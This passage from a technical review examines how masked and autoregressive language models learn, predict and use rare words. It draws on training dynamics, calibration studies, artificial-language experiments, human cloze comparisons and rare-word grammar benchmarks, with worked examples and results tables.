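With most of the answer visible, even rare tokens were fairly easy to recover. Once more than about half was hidden, the probabilities fell for all tokens, but most for rare ones. The study has no autoregressive model for comparison, and its results are for subword tokens in mathematical text. It also varied the amount of visible context, but not which side of the token that context was on. Still, it suggests that a masked model's usual advantage, which Dudy and Bedrick's test removed, is largest on rare words.

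Distance from the known text has a similar effect. *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which a masked diffusion model received a question followed by 128 gap markers and predicted all the gaps in one step. The most likely tokens fitted the topic near the question, but further away they were more and more often common tokens or punctuation. The same happened with 100 different prompts. A model with accurate probabilities would do this too, because it has almost no information about the hundredth word of an unwritten answer.

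#### The number of predictions

Because BERT's training scores only about 15% of positions, it can miss a very rare word altogether. If a word occurs ten times, the probability that training never selects it in one pass is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Hiding 30% of positions cuts this to about 3%. (The occurrences that a masked model does not predict are still useful as context for other words, so they are not wasted.)

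Hiding more of the text gives a masked model more words to predict but less context for each. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained masked models with 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens hidden, and no single share was best across model sizes and tasks. They did not look at word frequency. Judging by Parashar and colleagues' results, losing context should hurt predictions of rare words the most, but rare words also most need the extra predictions.

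In the same experiments, autoregressive training worked better when the amount of text was limited. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on the same text in the same order for 42,000 steps, then adapted them to other tasks. Autoregressive models led on sentence classification and question answering until about step 10,000, and on document search until about step 20,000. The masked models then caught up and often overtook them.

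Even a huge corpus contains few examples of a rare word. The early advantage of autoregressive training might therefore last much longer for rare words than for common ones, though nobody has tested this.

The advantage may also depend on how often training repeats the same text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that masked diffusion models outperform autoregressive models when text is limited and training makes many passes through it, provided training runs long enough. Masked diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so the same sentence provides many different prediction problems. For a word that occurs in only five sentences, this might partly make up for the smaller number of predictions per pass.

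#### Words in several pieces

Random masking is particularly weak on rare words that the vocabulary splits into pieces. Suppose a three-piece word, such as "souvenir", occurs 100 times in the training text. An autoregressive model predicts its first piece 100 times without seeing the other two. If training hides each piece independently, the expected numbers for a masked model in one pass are as follows:

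| Share of tokens hidden | Predictions of the first piece | With both other pieces visible | With both other pieces hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 30 | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

BERT's training hides about 15% of tokens, so a word split into three pieces is completely hidden only about once in every 300 occurrences. Only then must the model predict the whole word from its context. When some of the pieces are still visible, the model usually just has to complete the spelling, which teaches it little about where the word belongs. A common word with its own vocabulary entry does not have this problem, because hiding its one token hides the entire word. Some later versions of BERT solve the problem for split words by hiding all the pieces of a chosen word together.

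A further difficulty arises when a masked model fills several gaps at once. It gives each gap its own probabilities, and the probability of a combination is simply their product:

P(all hidden tokens) = product of p(hidden token | the visible tokens)

Suppose that ten rare words are equally likely in some context and that each has three pieces, none shared. Each word should have a probability of 0.1. If a model fills the three gaps independently, it gives each piece a probability of 0.1, so each word gets 0.1³, or 0.001. The ten words together get 1%, and the other 99% goes to mixtures of pieces from different words, most of which are not words. An autoregressive model avoids this because it conditions its prediction of each piece on the pieces before it.

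This did not affect the predictions in Dudy and Bedrick's test, where the models added one piece at a time. It matters more for masked diffusion models, which gain speed by filling several gaps in one step.

### When each kind of model learns a word

Chang and Bergen's experiment removes several of the differences between Dudy and Bedrick's models. They trained GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. One LSTM used only the preceding words, and the other used the words on both sides. They trained all four models on the same books and Wikipedia articles, about 852 million tokens.

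Chang and Bergen tested 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary, such as "walk", "eat" and "lollipop". At about 200 points during training, they measured each word's average surprisal (its loss in bits) on up to 512 occurrences in new text. They counted a word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached for that word.

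The logarithm of a word's frequency alone explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when each of the four models learned a word, compared with about 1% in children. All four models learned words such as "a", "and" and "for" early, and words such as "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" late.

This very close relationship is partly due to how "learned" is defined. Random guessing gave a surprisal of 14.9 bits, and the left-to-right LSTM's best value for "for" was 4.4, so the halfway cut-off is about 9.7 bits, or a probability of about 1 in 800. "For" is far more common than that in English, so a model can reach the cut-off just by learning the word's frequency, without using context. It can't do this for "lollipop", which is too rare. Chang and Bergen tried other cut-offs and found that more frequent words were still learned first, but any cut-off of this kind favors common words.

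Early in training, the predictions of all four models, both masked and autoregressive, moved towards the overall frequencies of the tokens, whatever the context. For "lollipop", this made the predictions worse than random guessing, because the word is rarer than the average vocabulary entry. The predictions then came to reflect the immediately neighbouring words, and only later more of the context.

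The effect of frequency did not disappear with training. In all four models, the lowest surprisal reached for a word also depended strongly on the word's frequency. But none of the test words was extremely rare. Each occurred at least 100 times in the text that Chang and Bergen set aside, which implies at least roughly one occurrence per two million words. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about words that appear only a few times in a model's training data.

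One difference between the families was that, after allowing for frequency, the left-to-right models learned nouns and grammatical words later than verbs and adjectives, while the models with context on both sides showed no significant difference between word classes. Most rare words in ordinary text are nouns and names, so left-to-right models might struggle more with rare words for this reason. But this finding is about the speed of learning, and Chang and Bergen do not report whether the final gap between common and rare words was wider in one family.

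Their measure also uses only the places where the word occurs, so a model that gave "lollipop" a high probability everywhere would seem to have learned it well. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) proposes measures that also include places where a word does not belong.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) supports the main finding for a wider range of words. It reports that models learn more frequent tokens earlier on average, across the entire frequency range, and that rare tokens account for much of what models learn late in training.

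*From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) allows a rough comparison of fully trained models in Spanish. It reports correlations between surprisal and frequency for 225 nouns in one GPT-type model, mGPT, and two BERT-type models, BETO and BERTIN. When the nouns appeared in a fixed sentence frame, the correlations were −0.28 for mGPT, −0.38 for BETO and −0.30 for BERTIN. In natural sentences they were −0.20, −0.24 and −0.24. More frequent nouns tended to have lower surprisal in every model, and the relationship was slightly stronger in the BERT-type models. With only 225 nouns, differences this small could easily be chance, and the models were trained on different text. The frequencies came from speech to children, which is a poor guide to word frequencies in any of the models' training data.

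### Newer comparisons on the same training text

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 control for training text much better than Dudy and Bedrick could, but none reports how well the models predict words of different frequencies.

The closest match is Ettin, a set of paired models from *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025). Each pair has one masked and one autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same text with the same recipe. They differ only in the direction of their context and in what they predict. The models have 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The masked models had 30% of tokens hidden for most of their training and 15% in the last phase.

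The masked models were better at classifying text and finding documents, and the autoregressive models were better at most text generation tasks. A masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while an autoregressive model with 400 million scored 88.2%. The autoregressive models had a large lead on trivia questions, whose answers are often names. This lead might reflect better prediction of rare words, but it could equally come from the format, since Weller and colleagues had to make the masked models generate text by placing three gap markers at the end and repeatedly filling the first one.

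Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also did not test their models on rare-word prediction. Their closest task was labelling individual words, which includes identifying names. The autoregressive models matched the masked ones on this task and clearly beat them at 610 million parameters. However, recognising that a word is a name is much easier than predicting which name comes next.

Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the variety of words that the two kinds of model produce. He trained one of each on the same 50 million tokens of simple children's stories and generated 1,000 samples from each. The masked diffusion model used 5,754 different words, about 7% more than the autoregressive model's 5,360. Nearly all the autoregressive samples (99.8%) began with "Once".

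The diffusion model's larger vocabulary is weak evidence that it handles rare words better. Vicentino sampled the autoregressive model at a temperature of 0.8 and only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability, and both settings suppress rare words. The diffusion model had a penalty on repeated words, which pushes it towards less common ones. It also had 32% more parameters and made occasional grammatical errors, and Vicentino trained each model only once. Counting different words also doesn't show whether the rare ones fit their context.

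*LongTail-Swap* sorts its results by word frequency and finds that model designs differ more on rare words than on common ones. However, it tests how models choose between two sentences, not how they predict a missing word.

The Ettin models would allow a much cleaner version of Dudy and Bedrick's experiment. Weller and colleagues published the training text in the order the models received it, along with 236 versions of each model saved during training. Researchers could count exactly how often a word had appeared in each model's training text, then compare the two models in a pair on that word, both with the text to its right hidden and with it visible.

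## Are rare words under-predicted or only harder to predict?

Low accuracy on rare words does not prove that models give them too little probability. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows the true probability of a word in ordinary text. The best evidence of under-prediction comes from models trained on an artificial language, where every true probability is known. That evidence is about rare sentences, so it supports the claim about rare words only indirectly.

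### Why a perfect model fails on rare words

In the earlier example with "dog", "cat" and "poodle", a perfect model never guessed the rare word. This can happen even where the next word is usually a rare one. Suppose "dog" has a true probability of 0.3 in some context, and ten rarer nouns, such as "poodle" and "whippet", have 0.07 each. A perfect model always guesses "dog" and is right 30% of the time, although the next word is one of the rarer nouns 70% of the time. No other way of guessing is right more often. A model that picked its guesses at random, in proportion to the true probabilities, would guess the rarer nouns as often as they occur but be right only 14% of the time.

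Accuracy also fails to separate this perfect model from two faulty ones:

| Model | Probability of "dog" | Probability of each rarer noun | Top-1 accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.30 | 0.07 | 30% | 2.22 |
| Too much on the common word | 0.50 | 0.05 | 30% | 2.30 |
| Too much on the rare words | 0.10 | 0.09 | 30% | 2.38 |

The loss does differ, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text. So the gap Dudy and Bedrick found between common and rare words is compatible with any of these three models.

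### What training should guarantee

One test of under-prediction does not require the true probabilities. It uses the earlier result about the output layer's bias parameters, which holds on the training text:

slope of the average loss with respect to bᵥ = average predicted probability of v − frequency of v

Suppose a vocabulary entry makes up 10 in every million training tokens, but the model gives it an average probability of 4 in a million. The slope of the loss with respect to the entry's bias is then −6 in a million, so raising the bias would lower the loss. At a true optimum the slope is zero, so the average probability equals the entry's frequency, however hard the entry is to predict. Even a model that ignored context would, there, give each entry a probability equal to its overall frequency.

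If a rare entry gets too little probability on average, something other than difficulty must be the cause. Possible causes include a biased optimiser and unfinished training. Unfinished training affects rare entries most, because simple gradient descent corrects them much more slowly. If one entry makes up 1% of the text, another makes up 0.001%, and both are under-predicted by the same proportion, the slope of the loss is a thousand times steeper for the common entry.

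Regularisation, meaning methods that stop a model from fitting its training text too closely, changes which predictions are optimal, but it does not necessarily lower the probabilities of rare entries. In label smoothing, for example, the training target typically gives 90% of the probability to the correct entry and spreads the other 10% evenly over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, one that occurs once per million tokens would end up with an average probability of 2.9 in a million, nearly three times its frequency.

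The remaining possibility is failure to generalise, since the two numbers have to match only on the training text. Word counts in that text are themselves a slightly misleading guide to new text. The statistician I. J. Good published a correction in 1953, now called the Good–Turing estimate. If Nᵣ is the number of word types that occur *r* times among *N* words, then:

estimated true frequency of a word seen r times = ((r + 1) / N) × (Nᵣ₊₁ / Nᵣ)

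Suppose a text of 10 million words has 60,000 different words that occur once and 20,000 that occur twice. The Good-Turing formula estimates that a word seen once has a true frequency of about 0.67 per 10 million, not 1, and that words absent from the text should together make up 0.6% of new text. A model that matched the training counts exactly would give the words seen once too much probability and the unseen words none.

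The result also depends on the output layer having a bias for each entry. BERT's has one, but GPT-2's does not, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*. GPT-2 instead adds one learned list of numbers to *h* in every context. In its smallest version this list has 768 numbers, and the same reasoning gives 768 conditions at the optimum:

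Σᵥ (average predicted probability of v − frequency of v) × wᵥ = 0

These are too few to force all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 differences to zero. An excess for some entries can offset a shortfall for another with similar weights.

Kobayashi and colleagues used 5,000 passages of web text to measure how closely models' average predictions match word frequencies. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2, and 0.20 and 0.21 for two sizes of BERT. The word frequencies for BERT came from Wikipedia and books, so some of its higher divergence may reflect the difference between those sources and the web.

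We can learn little about rare words from these figures because common words dominate the KL divergence. In the earlier 50,000-word example, a model that gave every word in the rarer half of the vocabulary half its proper probability would have a divergence of only about 0.012.

A correct average can hide large mistakes on a rare word. Suppose a word occurs once in 100,000 positions and is possible in only ten of them, with a true probability of 0.1 in each. A model could give the word a probability of 0.05 in each of those ten and spread the other half of the total probability over the remaining 99,990. Its average would still be correct, so it would pass the test, but it would give the word half the probability it should wherever the word actually occurred.

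Machine translation systems seem to be too unsure in some predictions of rare words and too confident in others. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) sorted tokens into the 3,000 most frequent, the next 9,000 and the rest. The rarest group contributed disproportionately to both kinds of error. The under-confidence was milder for language pairs with more training data.

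### An artificial language with known probabilities

In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) replaced English with a language whose probabilities they could compute exactly, so that they could test models context by context. They trained GPT-2-medium from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and defined the language as whatever this source model generates. They sampled from it at temperature 0.85 to make the language about as predictable as real text. In this language, "so what's going to happen?" has a true probability of about one in 36 million.

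They then trained new models on a million sentences from the source model and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. For each sentence they computed:

error = ln(new model's probability) − ln(true probability)

An error of −1 means the new model gives the sentence about 37% of its true probability. One of the new models was another GPT-2-medium, with the same design as the source model, so it could in principle have reproduced the language perfectly.

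All the new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. GPT-2-medium did only slightly better than GPT-2-small. After about five passes through the training sentences, its error on them was close to zero for common and rare ones alike. On sentences it hadn't trained on, the error never reached zero, and the gap between common and rare ones hardly changed.

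The zero error on training sentences is weak evidence that the model has learned the language well. A model that had completely memorised a million different sentences would give each a probability of about one in a million, far above the true value for most of them. Partial memorisation could therefore offset the errors of a model that has learned the language imperfectly, giving an error of zero.

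LeBrun and colleagues next checked whether the models needed more data. They drew 500,000 new sentences in each of 60 rounds, for a total of 30 million. The errors shrank at first and then levelled off, but much more data might still reduce them. If the error were proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, the sixtieth round would reduce it by less than 0.2%, which is hard to tell from no change, but doubling the data would reduce it by about 7%.

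The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to one, so a model that underestimates some must overestimate others. The models did not overestimate the most common sentences, so the missing probability had to be elsewhere. To find where it went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The new model's probabilities were about right after a few edits and too high after more. It also gave too much probability to strings of random tokens.

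The same patterns appeared when a pre-trained GPT-2 was the source of the language. The underestimation also remained when the new models started from pre-trained versions of GPT-2.

### How much of this is a fault?

Some of the underestimation is a mathematical certainty. Averaged over sentences drawn from the true language, the error is:

average of ln(model's probability / true probability) = −KL(true distribution ‖ model's distribution)

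The KL divergence cannot be negative, so any imperfect model underestimates such sentences on average, even if it gives rare words too much probability. In the example with "dog", the third model's average error is 0.3 × ln(0.10/0.30) + 0.7 × ln(0.09/0.07), or about −0.15.

The growth of the error with rarity is more informative, because no theorem requires it, but it has two possible explanations. The model may give rare sentences too little probability as a group, or its estimates for them may only be less precise. Imprecise estimates can produce a negative average error even when the total probability is right. Suppose two sentences each have a true probability of one in a million, and a model gives them 1.5 and 0.5 in a million. Their combined probability is correct, but the average error in their log probabilities is −0.14.

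Among strings with the same low true probability, the model assigned too little probability to those that came from the language and too much to strings damaged by many edits. Some probability had therefore moved from well-formed rare sentences to nonsense. How much is unclear, because LeBrun and colleagues measured the error on individual damaged strings, not the total probability of all such strings. The new models' training data also contained almost no nonsense, so the models had little chance to learn exactly how improbable it should be.

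Sentence length can confound the comparison, since long sentences are usually less probable than short ones. If a model had an average error of −0.1 per token, its total error would be −1 on a sentence of 10 tokens and −4 on one of 40. The longer, rarer sentence would look worse even though the model predicted its tokens equally well.

LeBrun and colleagues tested whether equal per-token errors adding up over longer sentences could explain the trend by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length. The actual errors on long sentences were larger than this estimate, so the build-up does not fully explain the trend. However, the test did not compare common and rare sentences of the same length, which would show how much of the trend comes from rarity itself.

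Length also affects another of their findings. They made more and less predictable versions of the language by changing the temperature, and among sentences of equal probability, errors were smaller in the less predictable versions. They concluded that models tend to spread probability too evenly. But judging by the perplexities they report, a sentence with a log probability of −50 would have roughly 20 tokens in the most predictable version and 9 in the least predictable. Some of the difference in error may therefore come from comparing long sentences with short ones.

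Most importantly for frequency bias, a rare sentence need not contain rare words. In the artificial language, the fragment "anticipating experience" has a log probability of −21.7. Another sample begins "this is the reason i'd like to take advantage of these ideas" and continues in equally ordinary words, but its log probability is −53.1, making it trillions of times less probable. LeBrun and colleagues did not sort the errors they measured by word frequency, although they could have obtained the true probability of every token from the source model.

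Kar did sort errors by frequency in a smaller invented language with 2,048 entries, and found that the result depended heavily on the optimiser.

LeBrun and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. For example, one of its sentences mentions a woman "and her husband, elizabeth bailey". They expect real language to be harder to learn, which would make the errors larger, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

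### Large models and real text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found a related problem in much larger models trained on real text. They compared each model's average loss on human writing with its entropy, which is its average loss on text it generated. If a model's probabilities were correct, its text would be statistically the same as human text, and the two numbers would be equal.

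They tested base models, which are trained only to predict text, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 5,000 passages each from Wikipedia, short stories and computer code. Entropy was higher than the loss on human text, and the gap widened as the generated text grew longer. For Wikipedia and stories, larger models were hardly better than small ones.

This fits the idea that models spread probability too evenly, but it does not show that they under-predict rare words. Cao and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. When a model generates something it rarely saw in training, it has little idea what should come next, and its later predictions go astray. In their simplified version, a model goes astray whenever it generates a token that it saw exactly once. If a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α and the model has seen *m* tokens, the chance of this at each step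 is roughly proportional to:

m^(1/α − 1)

With α at 1.1, ten times as much training text reduces the chance by only 19%. A model could give every rare word exactly the right probability and still have this problem, because it lacks information about what follows the word.

The finding also does not extend to chat assistants, which are trained further on how to respond to requests. Cao and colleagues found that this instruction tuning lowers entropy, and that in the largest models, entropy ended up too low.

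### Comparison with people

Models' predictions can also be compared with how people fill gaps in sentences, which psychologists call the cloze task. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who supply it. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared three models with human answers to 3,085 short English sentences missing their last word, with at least 100 answers per sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most popular answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". GPT-2's top five were "bee", "swarm", "hive", "black" and "bad".

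GPT-2, RoBERTa and the small model Pythia-160M all tended to give people's answers too little probability, often by several orders of magnitude. Pythia ranked popular answers too low and answers that few people gave too high, and its top prediction matched the most popular human answer only 28% of the time. An answer that few people gave is not necessarily a rare word in English.

A larger Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, came closer to the human figures. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found that it still gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people had supplied. The gap was smaller for answers that almost everyone or almost no one gave.

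A gap like this can appear even when the model is right about English. In the cloze task each person normally gives one answer, so the argument about the best single guess applies to people too. If everyone knew that "dog" had a probability of 0.3 and the ten rarer nouns 0.07 each, and gave their best guess, "dog" would have a cloze probability of 1. A perfect model would then seem to underestimate "dog" badly and overestimate the rarer nouns.

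The tasks also differ, because people were finishing a sentence while GPT-2 was predicting the next word, which need not be the last. "Black" and "bad" are reasonable continuations of "feared encountering a", but they need a noun after them. Any probability the model gives to such words leaves less for the nouns people supplied. Jacobs and Grobol partly corrected for this by rescaling the model's probabilities to add up to one over the human answers. The mismatch remained, but after rescaling, the model can give some answers too little probability only if it gives others too much.

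Small samples create a further problem for rare answers. Suppose 50 words each have a true probability of 0.1% in some context. If 100 people answer, about five of these words will appear, usually once each, giving them a cloze probability of 1%. A perfect model would appear to underestimate those five words tenfold, and the comparison would leave out the 45 or so words that nobody gave. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that people and models agree less on less probable words, and suggests that sparse human answers may be part of the reason.

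The most direct evidence on frequency bias comes from Jacobs and Grobol's study. Across the answers people gave, the models' probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.19 with word frequency in Wikipedia, compared with 0.01 for human cloze probabilities. The models therefore leaned slightly more towards common words than people did. But the study scored only the first subword token of each answer, which makes words that split into several tokens look more probable than they are. It also covered only words that people supplied, and about half of all responses were very common words.

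In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) used reading times, which can provide information even about words that nobody would supply in a cloze task. People generally take longer to read unexpected words. GPT-2's probabilities predicted four of six reading-time measures better than cloze probabilities did. This advantage disappeared when Nair and Oh estimated GPT-2's probabilities from as few samples as there were human answers, which suggests that small samples are a major weakness of cloze data.

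They also tested whether GPT-2's predictions for rare words help predict reading times. They gave every token that occurs fewer than about ten times per million words the same very small probability in every context. The altered probabilities predicted reading times significantly less well, so GPT-2's original distinctions among rare words captured something about how people read them.

Reading times are much weaker evidence of whether those probabilities are too low overall. If GPT-2 gave every rare word half its proper probability, the surprisal of each would be one bit too high. Nair and Oh's statistical analysis also accounted for word frequency, so it could attribute much of this one-bit difference to frequency and still predict reading times well.

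## Do models use rare words correctly?

A model can give "flounce" a very low probability in every context and still treat it correctly as a verb that takes no object. Tests of rare-word use therefore have to separate a model's knowledge of a word from the word's low probability. On such tests, large models handle the grammar of rare words almost as well as that of common words. Small models do much worse on words that appeared only once or twice in their training text, particularly on meaning. These results are compatible because a word that is rare in English still occurs many thousands of times in a large model's training text.

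### How minimal pairs cancel rarity

The log probability of a word in a context has two parts:

ln P(word | context) = ln P(word) + fit

P(word) is the word's overall probability, and the fit is the logarithm of how many times more probable the context makes it. A rare word has a low P(word) but can fit a context as well as any common word.

When two sentences differ in one word, the gap between their log probabilities is roughly as follows, leaving aside any effect on later words:

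gap = [ln P(good word) − ln P(bad word)] + [fit of good word − fit of bad word]

If the two words are equally common, the first bracket is zero and only the fits matter. For example, White and Arase contrast "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" with "All fitters are toiled by most laymen". Both verbs are in the same frequency band, so a model gains little by choosing the more common one. Other pairs contain the same rare words, as in "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

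Words in the same band can still differ in frequency, by up to 10 times in the rarest band and 100 times in the most common. *LongTail-Swap* controls for this difference by swapping two words between two sentences. "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". A model passes if it gives the two correct sentences a higher average log probability than the two incorrect ones. Each swapped word appears once in the correct pair and once in the incorrect pair, so P(word) cancels out.

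The measured link between word frequency and accuracy depends heavily on whether models are scored on four sentences or on ordinary pairs. In a *LongTail-Swap* task on word endings, the rank correlation for models trained on 100 million words was 0.93 with four sentences and −0.34 with pairs.

Because P(word) cancels, these tests cannot detect under-prediction. A model that gave "boat" half its proper probability in every context would get the same score.

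### Rare words in large models

White and Arase rewrote BLiMP, a standard English test of 67 grammatical patterns such as the passive and subject-verb agreement. For each pattern, they generated 1,000 sentence pairs in each of their three frequency bands, changing the nouns, verbs and adjectives but not the grammatical words or names. They compared the probabilities seven base models assigned to the sentences.

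| Model | Common words | Middle band | Rare words | Change, common to rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |

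The average log probability per word was 2.58 lower in sentences with the rarest words than in those with the most common words. That makes each word about 13 times less probable on average, and an eight-word sentence hundreds of millions of times less probable. But the grammatical sentence was still typically about 14 times as probable as the ungrammatical one when the words were rarest, compared with about 15 times when they were most common.

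The fall in probability is roughly what the difference in word frequency would cause by itself, so it is not a sign of under-prediction. Only about three of the eight words in a sentence change between bands, so the fall amounts to a factor of several hundred for each changed word. The median word in the common band is about 160 times as frequent as the median word in the rare band, and the extremes are further apart.

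Familiar word combinations do not explain the steady accuracy either. White and Arase looked up pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs missing from the corpus rose from 17.7% in the common band to 86.3% in the rare band, but average accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points.

Rare words also split into more pieces, which raises the average sentence length from 9.7 to 14.0 subword tokens. When White and Arase compared only pairs of similar token length, the average loss was 2.4 points, so longer token sequences do not explain the decline. This comparison used only about a third of the pairs.

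Moving from common to rare words lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which is small compared with the errors models make on common words. Rewriting BLiMP with different common words lowered accuracy by about as much, a median of 1.6 points.

### Where rarity does harm

The average loss is small, but some individual patterns change a lot. White and Arase also tested the models by asking whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and comparing the probabilities of "Yes". The smaller Gemma model scored close to chance on this version, so the changes below are averages for the other six models. They are given in percentage points, going from common to rare words.

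| What the model must know | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | Change, sentence probability | Change, yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a verb can be passive | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman | −14.1 | −15.1 |
| Which noun a reflexive pronoun matches | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself | A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself | −9.9 | −17.9 |
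| The gender of a noun | Every opa isn't slicing himself | Every opa isn't slicing itself | −7.5 | −8.5 |
| Whether a verb can drop its object | Shysters thieve | Shysters chasten | −1.6 | −14.4 |
| Whether the subject is singular | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafe | +9.1 | +5.0 |

The losses occur mostly where the answer depends on a fact about one word. The spelling of "loll" doesn't show that it takes no object, and a model can learn that an "opa" is a grandfather only from texts that use the word. By contrast, the ending of "chafes" shows that it is singular, even to a reader who has never seen the verb.

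Rare words can even make subject-verb agreement easier by removing misleading word sequences. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong verb "have" would produce the familiar sequence "sergeants have". The rare version replaces "sergeants" with "zombis", and few texts contain "zombis have".

*Lexical Popularity* (2026) reports a similar contrast from a different kind of test, which reworded questions without changing their meaning. Models depended on overlap with the words in their training data, more in tasks that put language to use than in tasks about its form.

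For dropped objects, the measured effect of word rarity depends on the scoring method. Accuracy fell from 87.0% on common words to 72.6% on rare ones with the yes/no question, but only from 66.6% to 65.0% with sentence probabilities. Sentence probabilities showed little of this drop because they already distinguished poorly between common verbs. Over all 67 patterns, the six models lost between 1.6 and 4.5 points on the yes/no question, more than the table of sentence-probability scores suggests.

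Sentence probabilities are even less reliable for testing models trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B averaged 58.9% when scored by sentence probability and 88.3% on the yes/no question.

Some of the rare-word pairs are also hard for people. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 patterns, including eight chosen because models did worse on their rare-word versions. In those eight, when the speakers made a choice, they were right 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with rare ones. The share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% with common words to 32.5% with rare ones, and the speakers gave unknown words as the reason for more than half of those on rare-word pairs.

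On the same eight patterns, the models' yes/no accuracy fell by 6.7 points overall, but by 4.2 points on the pairs where at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence. Unclear test sentences may therefore account for over a third of the decline, although the sample is small and the bands contain different sentences.

### Words that a model has met once or twice

*LongTail-Swap* tests much smaller models from the BabyLM challenge, where participants train models on a corpus of 10 million or 100 million words. These amounts are closer to what a child hears than to the trillions of words used to train large models. The benchmark covers 16 models, made up of eight designs each trained on both corpora. Most have between 125 million and 150 million parameters.

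To build the test, the team counted the nouns and verbs in each corpus. They dropped any word whose related forms would lift its total count out of its band, so that a word like "introspected" would not pass as rare if "introspect" were common. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, then wrote example sentences, and the team exchanged words between them to make three tasks:

- WordSwap tests meaning by exchanging two words of similar frequency, as with "cat" and "boat".
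- InflectionSwap tests word endings by exchanging two forms of one word, which turns "He couldn't sleep last night" into "He couldn't sleeping last night".
- AgreementSwap exchanges singular and plural nouns, which turns "The strategist analyzes" into "The strategists analyzes".

Some words may occur only in sentences that reveal nothing about their meaning. To remove these from WordSwap, the team replaced the target word with the invented word "blick" and showed Llama one training sentence that contained it. Llama then had to pick which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. The team repeated this for both words and in both orders, and kept the test item only if Llama was right all four times.

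The following table gives the average fall in accuracy from the most to the least frequent band, in percentage points.

| Task | 10 million training words | 100 million training words |
|---|---|---|
| WordSwap | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| InflectionSwap | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| AgreementSwap | 12.6 | 7.9 |
| Overall | 20.8 | 16.3 |

The models were still clearly better than chance (50%) on words that occurred once. But the "blick" filter guarantees that the single training sentence was informative, so accuracy across all words that occur once would probably be lower. The word lists also contain errors, such as listing "heliolatry" and "lengthwise" as verbs.

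Meaning was worst affected in both corpora. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance for the rare construction "let alone", as in "He can't walk, let alone run". Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters learned its form but did not generalise correctly about its meaning.

### BERT-style, GPT-style and mixed models

The *LongTail-Swap* scores below are averages over all frequency bands, so the rare bands count as much as the common ones. The paper's headings and captions match the scores to different corpora. The scores here are labeled according to the headings, which give the higher scores to models trained on more text and so fit the paper's other experiments.

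| Model | Type | Overall, 10 million words | Overall, 100 million words | Meaning, 100 million words | Agreement, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | Mixed | 87.9% | 89.0% | 90% | 86% |
| LTG-BERT | Masked | 75.5% | 83.5% | 77% | 85% |
| MLSM | Masked | 83.0% | 82.4% | 74% | 87% |
| BabyLlama | Autoregressive | 79.6% | 80.8% | 84% | 77% |
| OPT | Autoregressive | 70.3% | 80.4% | 89% | 71% |
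| LSM | Masked | 82.3% | 79.8% | 72% | 82% |
| RoBERTa | Masked | 74.4% | 75.5% | 80% | 64% |
| AntLM | Mixed | 73.1% | 69.6% | 73% | 65% |

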